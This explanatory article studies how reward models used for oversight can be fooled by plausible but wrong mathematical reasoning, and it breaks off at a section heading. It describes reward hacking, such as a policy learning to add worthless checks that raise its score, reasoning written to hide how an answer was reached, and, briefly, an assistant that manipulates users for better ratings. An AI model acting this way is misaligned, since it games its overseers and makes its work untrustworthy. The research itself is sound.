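# Whether reward models can be fooled by plausible but wrong reasoning, and what follows for scalable oversight

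## Reward models and reasoning that is locally plausible but globally wrong

A reward model is an AI model trained to score another AI model's output. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several answers and to train the model that writes them. A high score for a piece of reasoning, such as a solution to a mathematics problem, should mean that the reasoning is correct, but a reward model can give a high score to a solution that reads well at every step and still reaches a false conclusion. How often this happens, and whether a model can learn during training to produce such solutions, matters for any plan to have AI systems check work that people cannot check themselves.

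### The models involved and what the scores are for

The policy is the model whose reasoning gets a score. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where it means whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is a language model, and its actions are the words it writes. Given a question, it writes a reasoning chain, a sequence of steps from the question to an answer.

What counts as one step is a matter of convention. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions. It first split each solution at its blank lines, but some solutions had so many blank lines that the pieces were too short to make sense alone, while others ran several inferences together in one long paragraph. A language model then moved the breaks so that each step held one complete piece of reasoning. Anyone who judges reasoning step by step has to decide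 where to divide it, and an error that falls between two steps under one division may fall inside a single step under another.

A learned judge is any trained model that scores another model's reasoning. Many reward models learn from people's preferences between two responses, but the ones that matter for reasoning mostly learn from correctness. An outcome reward model (ORM) gives a whole solution one score, and developers train it on solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. Comparing whole solutions with a PRM requires an aggregation rule, which turns the step scores into one number by taking their minimum, their product, their mean or just the last step's score. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to criticise a solution, without training it specially for the task. Zheng and colleagues call these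 prompted judges critic models. Unlike a PRM, which returns only a number for each step, a critic can write out its objection.

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal reward for a full or partial solution as the probability that it is correct given the question. A value estimate is instead the estimated chance of reaching a right answer from a given point. A correct step can have a low value estimate because it leads to a dead end, and an incorrect step can have a high one because the policy can notice the mistake and recover. Some PRMs nevertheless learn their step scores from value estimates.

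The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N, in which the policy writes N solutions to the same question and the user keeps the one the judge scores highest. Xu and colleagues, for instance, drew between 4 and 32 solutions per question. Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes the policy. The policy writes solutions, the judge scores them, a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats.

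In both uses, the judge's mistakes carry over into the result. A false positive is a wrong solution or step that the judge accepts. Many false positives are accidents that the policy cannot reliably produce. An exploitable false positive is one that the policy can learn to produce, whether on purpose or because training has reinforced it. The result is usually called reward hacking, which Xu and colleagues describe as a policy getting high scores without showing the behaviour its developers wanted. In the best-documented example, reward scores tend to rise with the length of a response, so training on them makes models write longer responses. Reasoning that satisfies the judge at each step but fails as a whole would be much harder to notice than added length.

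This need not cause alarm for school problems, because anyone can check a solution against a reference answer known to be correct. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that people cannot reliably judge unaided, and Zheng and colleagues present automatic error-finding as a step towards it. Their experience suggests that even experts start to need help at the level of competition mathematics. Their annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and only had to find the first error in a written solution, not solve the problem themselves. The annotators still hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which reduced both speed and quality, and Zheng and colleagues eventually gave them the reference solutions.

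Research mathematics has no such answer key. OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge in which leading experts posed questions from their own fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Experts are few and slow, which makes a learned judge attractive in this setting, but this is also where its errors would go unnoticed longest. Oversight is also harder than best-of-N selection, where the judge only has to rank solutions against one another. In oversight, the judge must decide whether a given solution is right, and Xu and colleagues suspect that current reward models are better at ranking than at verifying.

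### What "locally plausible" and "globally wrong" mean

A chain of reasoning is locally plausible to a judge if no step looks wrong to that judge given what comes before it. It is globally wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the premises.

In a mathematics problem with one definite answer, a conclusion that does not follow from the premises is normally also false, but elsewhere such a conclusion can be true. Suppose that every guest who left early took a taxi, and that Anna took a taxi. A chain of reasoning that concludes that Anna left early is globally wrong even if she did leave early, because the premises allow that she stayed to the end and then took a taxi.

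The words "to the judge in question" matter because plausibility depends on the judge. The same chain of reasoning can be plausible to a small PRM, implausible to a larger one and absurd to a mathematician. A step "looks wrong" to a PRM if it scores below some cut-off, and to a critic or a person if they object to it. An ORM doesn't score individual steps, so one can only ask whether it accepts a whole chain that some other judge finds plausible step by step.

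If a chain is locally plausible to a PRM, then by definition the PRM has accepted every step, and the chain will score well under most aggregation rules. (A product is the exception, since twenty steps at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.12.) Part of the question about fooling reward models is therefore trivial. The parts that need evidence are how many globally wrong chains are locally plausible to the judges that people actually use, what sort of flaw those chains contain, and whether a policy drifts towards them in training.

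### A small example, and the trouble with finding its error

Take the question: what is the sum of the solutions of √(x + 6) = x? A policy might write the following.

1. Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x².
2. Rearranging gives x² − x − 6 = 0, so (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0.
3. Hence x = 3 or x = −2.
4. The sum of the solutions is 3 + (−2) = 1.

The right answer is 3. With x = 3, both sides of the original equation equal 3. With x = −2, the left side is √4, which is 2, and the right side is −2. The root sign stands for the non-negative root, so −2 is not a solution.

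A judge that checks whether each line follows from the one before could easily pass all four steps. Step 1 is valid because equal numbers have equal squares. Step 2 is routine algebra. Step 3 is valid if it means that any solution of the original equation must be 3 or −2, and the arithmetic in step 4 is right. Every solution of the original equation also solves the squared one, but the squared one can have extra solutions, since 2 and −2 have the same square. Steps 1 to 3 therefore yield a list of candidates, and step 4 adds them up as though they were all solutions.

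One can blame step 4 for the words "the solutions". A teacher might instead blame step 1, because a careful solver writes down the condition x ≥ 0 when squaring. Someone else will say that no step is wrong but the check is missing. The wording alone can determine which step is wrong. If the policy had written "the solutions are 3 and −2" in step 3, that step would be plainly false. Under the guidelines that Zheng and colleagues gave their annotators, a step is erroneous if it leaves out a condition or justification on which the solution's validity depends. That definition covers this chain but doesn't establish which step contains the omission. Such disputes are so common that Zheng and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of their solutions, nearly all because the experts could not agree on a first error. A PRM trained on step labels learns whatever convention the labellers followed.

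### Where the flaw can sit

In the simplest case, one step is false and valid deductions follow it. Zheng and colleagues give an example from a small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly subtracts 360° to get cos 208°. It then applies a false rule, cos θ = cos(180° − θ), when the correct rule is cos θ = −cos(180° − θ). This gives cos(−28°), which the model correctly converts to cos 28°. That points to n = 28, but the right answer is 152. A judge that knows the rule could catch the error by looking at one line, but the whole chain is locally plausible to a judge that doesn't.

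In other chains, every step is valid but together they do not prove the conclusion. The square-root chain, for example, proves a statement and then relies on its converse. A chain can also miss a case. Suppose the question asks for the largest value of x² − 2x when x lies between 0 and 3. The policy finds that the slope is zero at x = 1, where the value is −1, calculates that the value at x = 0 is 0, and answers 0. Both values are right, but the policy never checked x = 3, where the value is 3. A policy can also answer the wrong question. Suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20% discount and the question asks how much the buyer saved. The policy correctly works out that the original price was £50, but gives that as its answer instead of the £10 saving.

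A judge that compares each line only with the lines before it cannot find gaps like these. To find them, it has to go back to the question and work out what the steps needed to establish. Xu and colleagues cut and altered the inputs of several reward models and concluded that such models mainly assess coherence. That is a reason to worry, because a solution to the wrong problem can still be coherent.

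A chain of reasoning can also start from a false or unproved premise and make only valid inferences from there. For example, someone might argue that every continuous function has a derivative at some point, that a given function is continuous, and that it therefore has a derivative at some point. The inference is valid, but the first premise is false, as Karl Weierstrass showed with a counterexample in 1872. Unlike a false step, a false premise isn't derived from earlier lines, so the judge has no derivation to check and must either know the fact or look it up. In research, the premise is often a citation of an earlier result, and checking that result can take longer than checking everything built on it. If the premise is merely unproved, such as a conjecture, the conclusion may be true, but the chain doesn't prove it.

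The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. For example, the square-root chain has a gap because it leaves out the assumption that squaring an equation never adds solutions. If that assumption is written out, the gap becomes a false premise. Zheng and colleagues divide errors into mathematical, logical, conceptual and completeness errors, but they did not ask annotators to assign these types because they thought the sorting was intractable. A rough division still helps when interpreting experiments, because a researcher who plants wrong numbers in solutions learns how well a judge detects wrong numbers but may learn very little about whether it would detect a missing case.

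### Steps after the first error

Once a chain contains an error, it is debatable how to judge the steps after it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a policy that calculates x = 2 when the correct value is x = 3. If the next line is "so 2x + 1 = 5", it follows from the previous line, but it is false because 2x + 1 is actually 7. The chain is also no longer on its way to a right answer, unless the policy goes back and corrects the mistake. A step score could reasonably measure whether the line follows, whether it is true, or whether the chain is on track, and labellers using different criteria will mark the line differently.

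In the cosine example, the policy applies the false rule and then uses the fact that cos(−28°) = cos 28°. This step is true and validly applied, but the answer is still wrong. Marking the step wrong would teach a judge to reject a correct identity, but marking it right gives the chain credit for steps that follow a fatal error. If the step scores are averaged, one bad step among many good ones barely lowers the overall score.

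Zheng and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking a model only for the position of the first wrong step, or −1 if it finds none. PRM800K, an earlier collection of human judgements on reasoning steps, avoids it in part of its test set by ending the complete solutions at the first error. Both are sensible ways to build a test, but neither settles what score a PRM should give the tenth step of a solution that went wrong at the third, which a PRM has to score when it is used.

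### Two problems that are easily confused with this one

If the square-root question asked for the largest solution instead, the policy would write the same first three steps, pick the larger of 3 and −2, and correctly answer 3. Its reasoning would have the same gap as before, because it never checks its candidates. But the chain would not be globally wrong, since 3 is the largest solution and this follows from the equation, even though the policy's steps don't establish it.

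Right answers reached by bad reasoning are more of a problem for training than for a user who only wants the answer. The labels used to train an outcome reward model (ORM) count these solutions as successes, as does any scheme that rewards only final answers. Zheng and colleagues found that such solutions are more common on harder problems, which they take as a sign that rewarding policies by the final answer has limits. Training this way risks strengthening a habit that worked by luck and would give a wrong answer to a different question.

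Written reasoning may also fail to reflect how the model reached its answer. A policy might recall from its training data that the answer to the equation is 3, then write a valid derivation, including the check, that played no part in producing the answer. This would mislead the reader about where the answer came from. A policy can also get from 3 and −2 to 1 by exactly the steps it wrote down, so that the chain accurately records a mistake. A reward model that scores validity evaluates only the text, and an argument's validity doesn't depend on how the policy reached the conclusion. Even a perfect judge of validity would give full marks to the derivation written for the recalled answer, so a supervisor who wants to know what a model is doing needs some other source of evidence.

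### The withdrawn OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects. It withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) relays the company's explanation that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and with it the construction that the other two relied on.

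A single sign error can invalidate a whole proof. Many theorems apply only under a condition, such as some quantity being positive. If an author gets the sign of that quantity wrong, the condition appears to hold when it does not. The author then applies the theorem, and every later line can follow correctly from a result that was never established.

One of the three manuscripts contained a false step, the sign error, which a sufficiently careful reader could have found there. The two dependent papers started from a false premise, because they had adopted a construction that did not work. A reader who trusted that construction could have checked either paper line by line without finding an error, and so could a learned judge that scored each paper separately.

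Three withdrawals out of 722 is a small share. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which they say is normal at the frontier of mathematics. But these counts include only the errors found so far, and they were made in the first few days. OpenAI had warned readers that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the theoretical computer science papers, quotes its caution that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

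A formalized result has a proof written in a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every inference. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. This check rules out false steps, missed cases and invalid uses of a converse. However, the computer does not check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and Leech and colleagues note that as of 10 October no one had confirmed this for the release. If a statement did differ, its proof would be correct but would answer a different question.

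## What a reward model's score measures

A reward model's score can estimate different quantities, depending on the labels the model was trained on. If a reward model gives 0.9 to the fourth step of a solution, the score may estimate the chance that the step is correct, or the chance that the policy will reach the right answer from there. A score for a finished solution may estimate the chance that the final answer is right. A user who mistakes one of these quantities for another can accept faulty reasoning even when the reward model is working as its developers trained it to.

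### Three quantities behind one number

In the cosine problem, the step that used the false rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) was wrong, so an ideal estimate of its correctness would be zero. But if the model recovers from that mistake one time in five, the step's value is 0.2. A correct first step on a problem that a policy solves once in twenty attempts has a value of only about 0.05.

The value of a step also depends on which policy continues the solution, since a stronger policy recovers from more mistakes. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that the correctness of a step, however, is a property of the reasoning and should not change with the policy. At the end of a solution, the policy has nothing left to write, so the value is just the chance that the answer already given is right.

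*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "process reward model" both for models that judge whether a step is correct and for models that estimate value. A user therefore can't tell from the name alone which of the two a step score estimates.

### How an outcome reward model learns

In an ORM's training data, a solution has the label z = 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and z = 0 if it doesn't. The ORM gives each solution a score r between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the ORM to reduce the binary cross-entropy loss, which Xu and colleagues write as

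L = −Σ [z log r + (1 − z) log(1 − r)],

where the sum runs over all the solutions. A right solution with a score of 0.9 adds −log 0.9, or about 0.11, to the loss. A wrong solution with the same score adds −log 0.1, or about 2.30.

Nothing in this formula refers to the reasoning. If the ORM cannot distinguish between the solutions in a group, it gives them all the same score r. If a share p of them are right, their average loss is −[p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r)], which is smallest when r = p. The ORM's loss is therefore lowest when it scores each solution by how often similar-looking solutions are right.

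Anything that correlates with right answers can therefore earn a high score. If 80% of the solutions that end by checking their result are right, and 50% of the rest are, an ORM that cannot follow the algebra will do best by giving 0.8 to every solution with a check and 0.5 to every solution without one. A wrong solution with a worthless check then scores 0.8. These scores are accurate on average, but only while the mix of solutions stays the same. If a policy learns to add worthless checks, the share of checked solutions that are right will fall while their scores stay at 0.8.

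*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows an ORM scoring a solution with a wrong answer above one with the right answer. In a question from a Hungarian national exam, an arithmetic sequence starts at 18, and its first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The seventh term must therefore be 0, so the terms fall by 3 and the 13th is −18. One solution added six 18s to get 90 instead of 108 and ended at −8. The ORM gave it 0.84, and gave a solution with the right answer 0.73.

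ORMs can also score unfinished solutions. During training, developers usually attach the same label to every word of a solution, so the ORM learns to predict the final result from any point. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) accordingly classes an ORM's scores on partial solutions as values. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses this to test individual steps by comparing the scores before and after each one. A mistake should lower the score, but so should a correct step towards a dead end, so a drop alone does not show which has happened.

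### The first comparisons of outcome and step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of training in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used a language model with 70 billion parameters and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if its information was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution "without undoing that step". Every earlier step got the label "correct", and every step from the mistake onwards got "incorrect". The researchers trained a PRM on the resulting 9,856 step labels, which covered 1,560 solutions, and an ORM on final answers alone.

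Each judge then helped to choose among 96 solutions per problem. 14.8% of the final answers were wrong with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM. Uesato and colleagues also measured trace error, the share of right-answer solutions that contain at least one wrong step. It was 4.4% with the ORM, 3.5% with the PRM, and 11.4% with a majority vote and no judge. The difference in trace error between the two judges means little, because the annotators often disagreed. The ORM's figure was 8.3% if one annotator's objection was enough and 0.6% if both had to object.

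So an ORM trained without step labels was nearly as good at avoiding bad steps as a PRM. Its step-by-step predictions agreed more often with the human step labels (85%) than with the outcome labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the ORM than working out the answer. They warn against generalising from this, because in mathematics a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer. In other fields bad steps can be rewarded, as when an assistant gets better ratings by manipulating its users.

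Training a policy on final answers alone had a clearer drawback. Its trace error was 19.8%, compared with 11.4% for one trained to imitate human solutions, although their final answers were about equally accurate. One problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The policy correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12.

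Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. They used MATH, a collection of competition problems, and trained their largest judges from the base version of GPT-4. Their human labels, released as PRM800K, cover about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed labellers solutions that their current PRM rated highly but whose final answers were wrong, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each.

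When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, its choice was correct 78.2% of the time. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions per question, the PRM reached 72.9%, the ORM 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. On the easiest fifth of the MATH problems, the ORM did slightly worse as the number of solutions rose. A larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM overrates, which best-of-N then selects.

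The two large judges had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained small judges on identical solutions, with the large PRM supplying the labels. Step labels again gave the best results. The small ORMs did better when the large PRM decided which solutions counted as correct, accepting only those with no step it rejected, than when a check of the final answer decided. Evidently, training the ORM to accept solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning had made it worse. Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between the two methods, and Lightman and colleagues point to scale as the reason. In their account, a few step labels help about as much as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears once there are enough of them.

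### Step labels from people

Human labels come closest to measuring whether a step is correct, but in two studies they also reflected a judgement about where the solution was heading. Lightman and colleagues asked labellers to mark a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable, appropriate and easy to verify, "positive" if it also made progress towards the solution, and "negative" otherwise. A true but unreasonable step would therefore get the same label as a false one. Uesato and colleagues likewise used a definition of "major mistake" that includes true steps that lead the wrong way.

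Labellers also make mistakes. Lightman and colleagues hired people who agreed with the researchers' labels on at least 75% of screening questions, and kept testing them afterwards. They told labellers the final answer but withheld the reference solution, to avoid favouring one method. A PRM trained on such labels learns to predict which steps these people would accept, and their judgment is a good guide to correctness only where they can follow the mathematics.

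Labelling stopped at the first error in a chain of reasoning, so the PRM was trained without labels for the steps after it. Its scores for those steps are extrapolations.

### Step labels from sampled completions

Human annotation is expensive, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with Monte Carlo estimation. They define the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". To label a step, they have a language model complete the solution from that step several times. Under their "hard" rule, the step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the reference answer. Under the "soft" rule, its label is the fraction that do. They labeled about 440,000 solutions using the hard rule, with eight completions for each step.

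The resulting PRM was better than an ORM at choosing among a 70-billion-parameter model's 256 solutions to each MATH problem, with 44.5% of its choices right, compared with 40.4% for the ORM. But the labels are value estimates, and the hard rule turns them into claims about correctness that the estimates do not support.

The rule can favour a recoverable mistake over a correct step in a hard problem. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model recovers from it in 20% of completions. If the eight completions are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds, so that the step is labelled correct, is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. Now suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of completions succeed. The chance that all eight fail, so that the step is labelled wrong, is 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

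More completions make the first problem worse. The wrong step has a 59% chance of passing with four completions and a 97% chance with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions, but became less accurate as the number of completions rose, which they attributed to false positives. Soft labels aren't pass-or-fail, but more sampling only brings them closer to the true value of 0.2, which still doesn't measure whether the step is correct.

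A stricter rule does not solve the problem either. If a step needs two successes out of eight, the wrong step's chance of passing falls from 83% to 50%, but the correct step's chance on the hard problem falls from 34% to 6%. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tried a range of thresholds and found that PRMs performed best when a step needed only one success and got worse as the threshold rose.

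On harder problems, label accuracy is well below the 86% figure. Xie and colleagues compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in PRM800K, using completions from seven models. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67%, and the largest model's labels were no more accurate than the smallest's. This fits the worked example, since a stronger model reaches the right answer more often from correct partial solutions, but also from wrong ones.

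A PRM can pick up these errors from its labels. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the task was to find the largest prime factor of 10,101. The solution correctly reached 481 but then treated it as prime, although it is 13 × 37. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels gave the incorrect step 88.9 out of 100. On another problem, the same PRM gave only 40.3 to a step that correctly converted the base-three number 212 to 23.

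The same pattern appears on a larger scale in reasoning about images. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 3.17 million steps, each labelled from sixteen completions, and found that only 3.57% were labelled "wrong". They then trained PRMs on two selections, each a quarter of the collection, with similar shares of wrong steps. The selection whose completions had lower success rates produced the weaker PRM. They attribute this to many of its "correct" steps being mistakes that got the label through a few lucky completions.

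### Step labels from a language model

A developer can also prompt a language model to label each step as correct or incorrect. The label is based on the step itself, so a wrong step isn't marked correct just because later steps recover from it. But if the labelling model misses a plausible mistake, that mistake enters the training data as a correct step, and the PRM learns to accept similar ones.

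Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for this job. On Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the PROCESSBENCH test, that model accepts 90.9% of the correct solutions but locates the first error in only 36.6% of the faulty ones. It seems to err towards accepting solutions, which is a problem when the errors are plausible.

Zhang and colleagues trained one PRM on each kind of label, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model. They tested how well each PRM located errors on PROCESSBENCH and how often it chose a right answer from eight solutions. The error-location score, F1, is the harmonic mean of how often the PRM finds the first error in a faulty solution and how often it accepts a correct one.

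| Source of labels | Training samples | Locating errors (average F1) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9 |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at locating errors, despite having less than a third as much training data. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 29.8% of faulty solutions and passed 86.3% of sound ones. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels found the first error in 12.1% and passed 54.4%. The human-labelled dataset, PRM800K, also contains different solutions, so this gap may not come from the labels alone. The Monte Carlo and language-model labels covered the same solutions, and the language model's labels were better overall. Monte Carlo labels came first only on the easy GSM8K problems.

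### Why best-of-N gave the opposite ranking

The order is reversed on best-of-8, but the differences are small, and a simple majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three PRMs. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N is the wrong test for a PRM because it checks only the final answer. Policies often reach right answers through wrong steps, especially on hard problems. If a PRM ignores the faulty step and picks such a solution, the test counts the choice as correct. Correctly rejecting the solution earns no credit, and may lower the PRM's score if it then picks one with a wrong answer.

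PROCESSBENCH includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A process reward model (PRM) trained on human labels located the error in 28.2% of them, while a PRM trained on the Monte Carlo labels from *Math-Shepherd* located it in 1.2%. The second result is expected because Monte Carlo labels rate a step by whether completions from it reach the right answer. These solutions recovered from their mistakes, so other completions from the same point will often recover too.

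Zhang and colleagues also found that in four publicly available PRMs, the lowest score fell on the last step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. They conclude that developers who tune PRMs for best-of-N have ended up with something closer to an ORM. On the 10,101 problem, for example, the Monte Carlo PRM gave its lowest score, 58.9, to the final answer and not to the step that treated 481 as prime. A value estimate should behave roughly like this on a wrong chain, because the chance of recovery shrinks as the solution nears its end, but this makes the lowest score useless for finding the error.

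### From step scores to one score

The rule for combining step scores into one score can decide which of two chains best-of-N selects. Suppose two chains have ten steps each. In the wrong chain, the judge gives 0.97 to nine steps and 0.55 to the faulty one, which is not the last. In the correct chain, it gives every step 0.90. Best-of-N selects the correct chain if the rule takes the minimum step score, but the wrong chain if it takes the product, the mean or the last step's score.

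| Aggregation rule | Wrong chain | Correct chain | Chain selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.928 | 0.900 | Wrong |
| Product | 0.418 | 0.349 | Wrong |
| Last step | 0.970 | 0.900 | Wrong |
| Minimum | 0.550 | 0.900 | Correct |

The judge detects the faulty step, scoring it far below all the others, but only the minimum rejects the wrong chain. The faulty step would have to score below 0.27 for the mean to reject the chain, and below 0.46 for the product to do so. Adding easy steps to the wrong chain would raise its mean further without correcting the error.

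Multiplying the step scores ranks the wrong chain above the correct one, 42% to 35%. If each score were the true chance that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product would be the chance that the whole chain is correct, which is why Lightman and colleagues use it, and this ranking would be justified. But a judge may give 0.90 to all ten steps because the solution's style is unfamiliar, and the product then compounds that one general doubt as if it were ten separate doubts. The product also favours short solutions, because leaving out a step removes a factor below 1. *StrictPRMBench* (2026) notes that deleting a necessary step can ruin a derivation while leaving its final answer unchanged, so a test that checks only answers would not detect the damage.

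The minimum can also fail, since it would select the wrong chain if a valid but surprising step in the correct chain scored 0.50. In practice, the choice of rule has often mattered less than the worked example suggests. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports slightly better results with the mean than with the minimum, but adopts the minimum on the grounds that a single error invalidates a proof. But these tests count right answers, so they cannot show which rule is best at rejecting bad reasoning.

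The right rule for combining step scores also depends on what they measure. Value estimates should not be multiplied. If a policy has an even chance of success at each of ten points, its overall chance is a half, not 0.5¹⁰. The last value estimate already accounts for the whole solution, and Zhang and colleagues found that the last-step rule worked best for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels. For PRMs trained on labels from people or a language model, the product and the minimum worked better. When labels stop at the first error, the PRM has usually had no labels for steps like the last one in a wrong chain, so there is little reason to trust that step's score.

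In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) try to give the last score a clear meaning. For each step, their PRM estimates the probability that the step breaks a valid chain and the probability that it repairs an invalid one. If the chain was valid with probability p before the step, the probability that it is valid afterwards is p(1 − break) + (1 − p) × repair. A step with a 60% chance of breaking a valid chain takes the score from 1 to 0.4. If the next step has no chance of breaking a valid chain and a 50% chance of repairing an invalid one, the score rises to 0.7. The final score therefore estimates whether any error remains unresolved, so an early mistake that the policy has corrected no longer counts against the solution.

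### When no step scores low

No aggregation rule can reveal a mistake that the judge has not marked down. Lightman and colleagues give an example of a mistake that their PRM missed. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball to hers. The problem asks for the chance that both bags end up as they began. The policy counted 5 × 6 = 30 ways to make the two moves. It then counted five ways that work, one for each colour, because the two balls must match, and answered 1/6. The PRM accepted the count of five. But Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour that Alice moved, and he can return either one, so ten ways work and the answer is 1/3.

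There the PRM missed a false step. Even a judge that scores every step correctly can be fooled when a chain leaves out a case. The earlier problem of finding the largest value of x² − 2x for x between 0 and 3 is an example. One chain checks the turning point and both ends of the range and answers 3. Another checks the turning point and x = 0, but not x = 3, and answers 0. Every calculation in both chains is correct and deserves a score of 1. Both chains therefore get 1 whether one takes the minimum, product, mean or last value of the scores, since they differ only in a calculation that the second chain leaves out.

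The only line that could score lower is the conclusion, "so the largest value is 0". Marking it down requires judging the whole argument at its last step, and a human labeller who overlooks the missing case will teach the PRM to overlook it too. Outcome labels and Monte Carlo labels do better because the reference answer is 3, so any solution that has settled on 0 counts as wrong. A judge trained on these labels may learn that solutions that check only one end of a range tend to fail, but it can learn this only from problems with known answers.

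## Coherence and validity: experiments that alter the reasoning on purpose

A chain of reasoning is coherent if its steps fit together and it reads like a typical good solution. It is valid if its conclusion follows from the information in the question. Most coherent solutions to school problems are also valid, so a judge could learn to score coherence and still do well on them. In the coat problem, however, a solution that gives the original price of £50 as the saving is coherent but not valid.

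Researchers can find out which property a judge responds to by editing solutions and comparing the scores before and after. According to *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), a sound judge's score should stay almost the same when an edit changes only the wording, but fall sharply when an edit breaks the logic. Edits to the logic are more informative, because a judge that measured only coherence would also ignore a change of wording.

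### Taking the question away

Xu and colleagues removed or altered one part of a judge's input at a time. They deleted the question, the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. They also paired solutions with the wrong questions and replaced the numbers in a question with random ones. Their judges were two PRMs from the open Skywork series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

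In tests on the smaller Skywork PRM, deleting the question generally affected the scores least. Deleting all the steps affected them much more, as did changing the question's numbers, especially on the easy GSM8K problems. Xu and colleagues then used the judges for best-of-N selection. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across four sets of math problems. The Skywork PRMs chose among 16 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, and the Llama judges chose among 8 from a much weaker 1-billion-parameter policy.

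| Judge | No selection | Full input | Question deleted | Wrong question | Last half deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM, 1.5 billion | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.6 |
| Skywork PRM, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama ORM | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.6 |
| Llama PRM | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 29.7 |

The smaller Skywork PRM picked a right answer 66.5% of the time when given the question and 66.1% without it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent and make little use of the question.

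The 0.4-point drop looks less negligible when compared with the gain from using a judge. The policy achieved 64.4% without one, and selection added only 2.1 points, so deleting the question removed about a fifth of the gain. For the Llama ORM, it removed 3.0 of the 10.4 points gained, nearly 30%. But small differences in these tests may be due to chance. With eight solutions per question, deleting the question raised the smaller Skywork PRM's accuracy on MATH problems from 84.6% to 86.4%.

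A more basic objection is that a solution usually restates its question. One that begins "Jeff walks 3 miles to work and 3 miles back" reveals much of the problem. A mathematician given sixteen solutions without the question could still reject many of the bad ones by spotting arithmetic errors. The result therefore doesn't show that judges ignore the question when they have it. In fact, the wrong question did far more harm than no question: it removed nearly all of the larger Skywork PRM's contribution and made both Llama judges worse than no selection.

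Without the question, nobody can tell when a good solution solves a different problem. If a solution to the coat problem ends at £50, a reader who hasn't seen the question has no reason to object. Since deleting the question made so little difference, either few of the sampled solutions had this flaw or the judges were already missing it when they had the question. Xu and colleagues' results fit both explanations.

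### Eight edits to the same solutions

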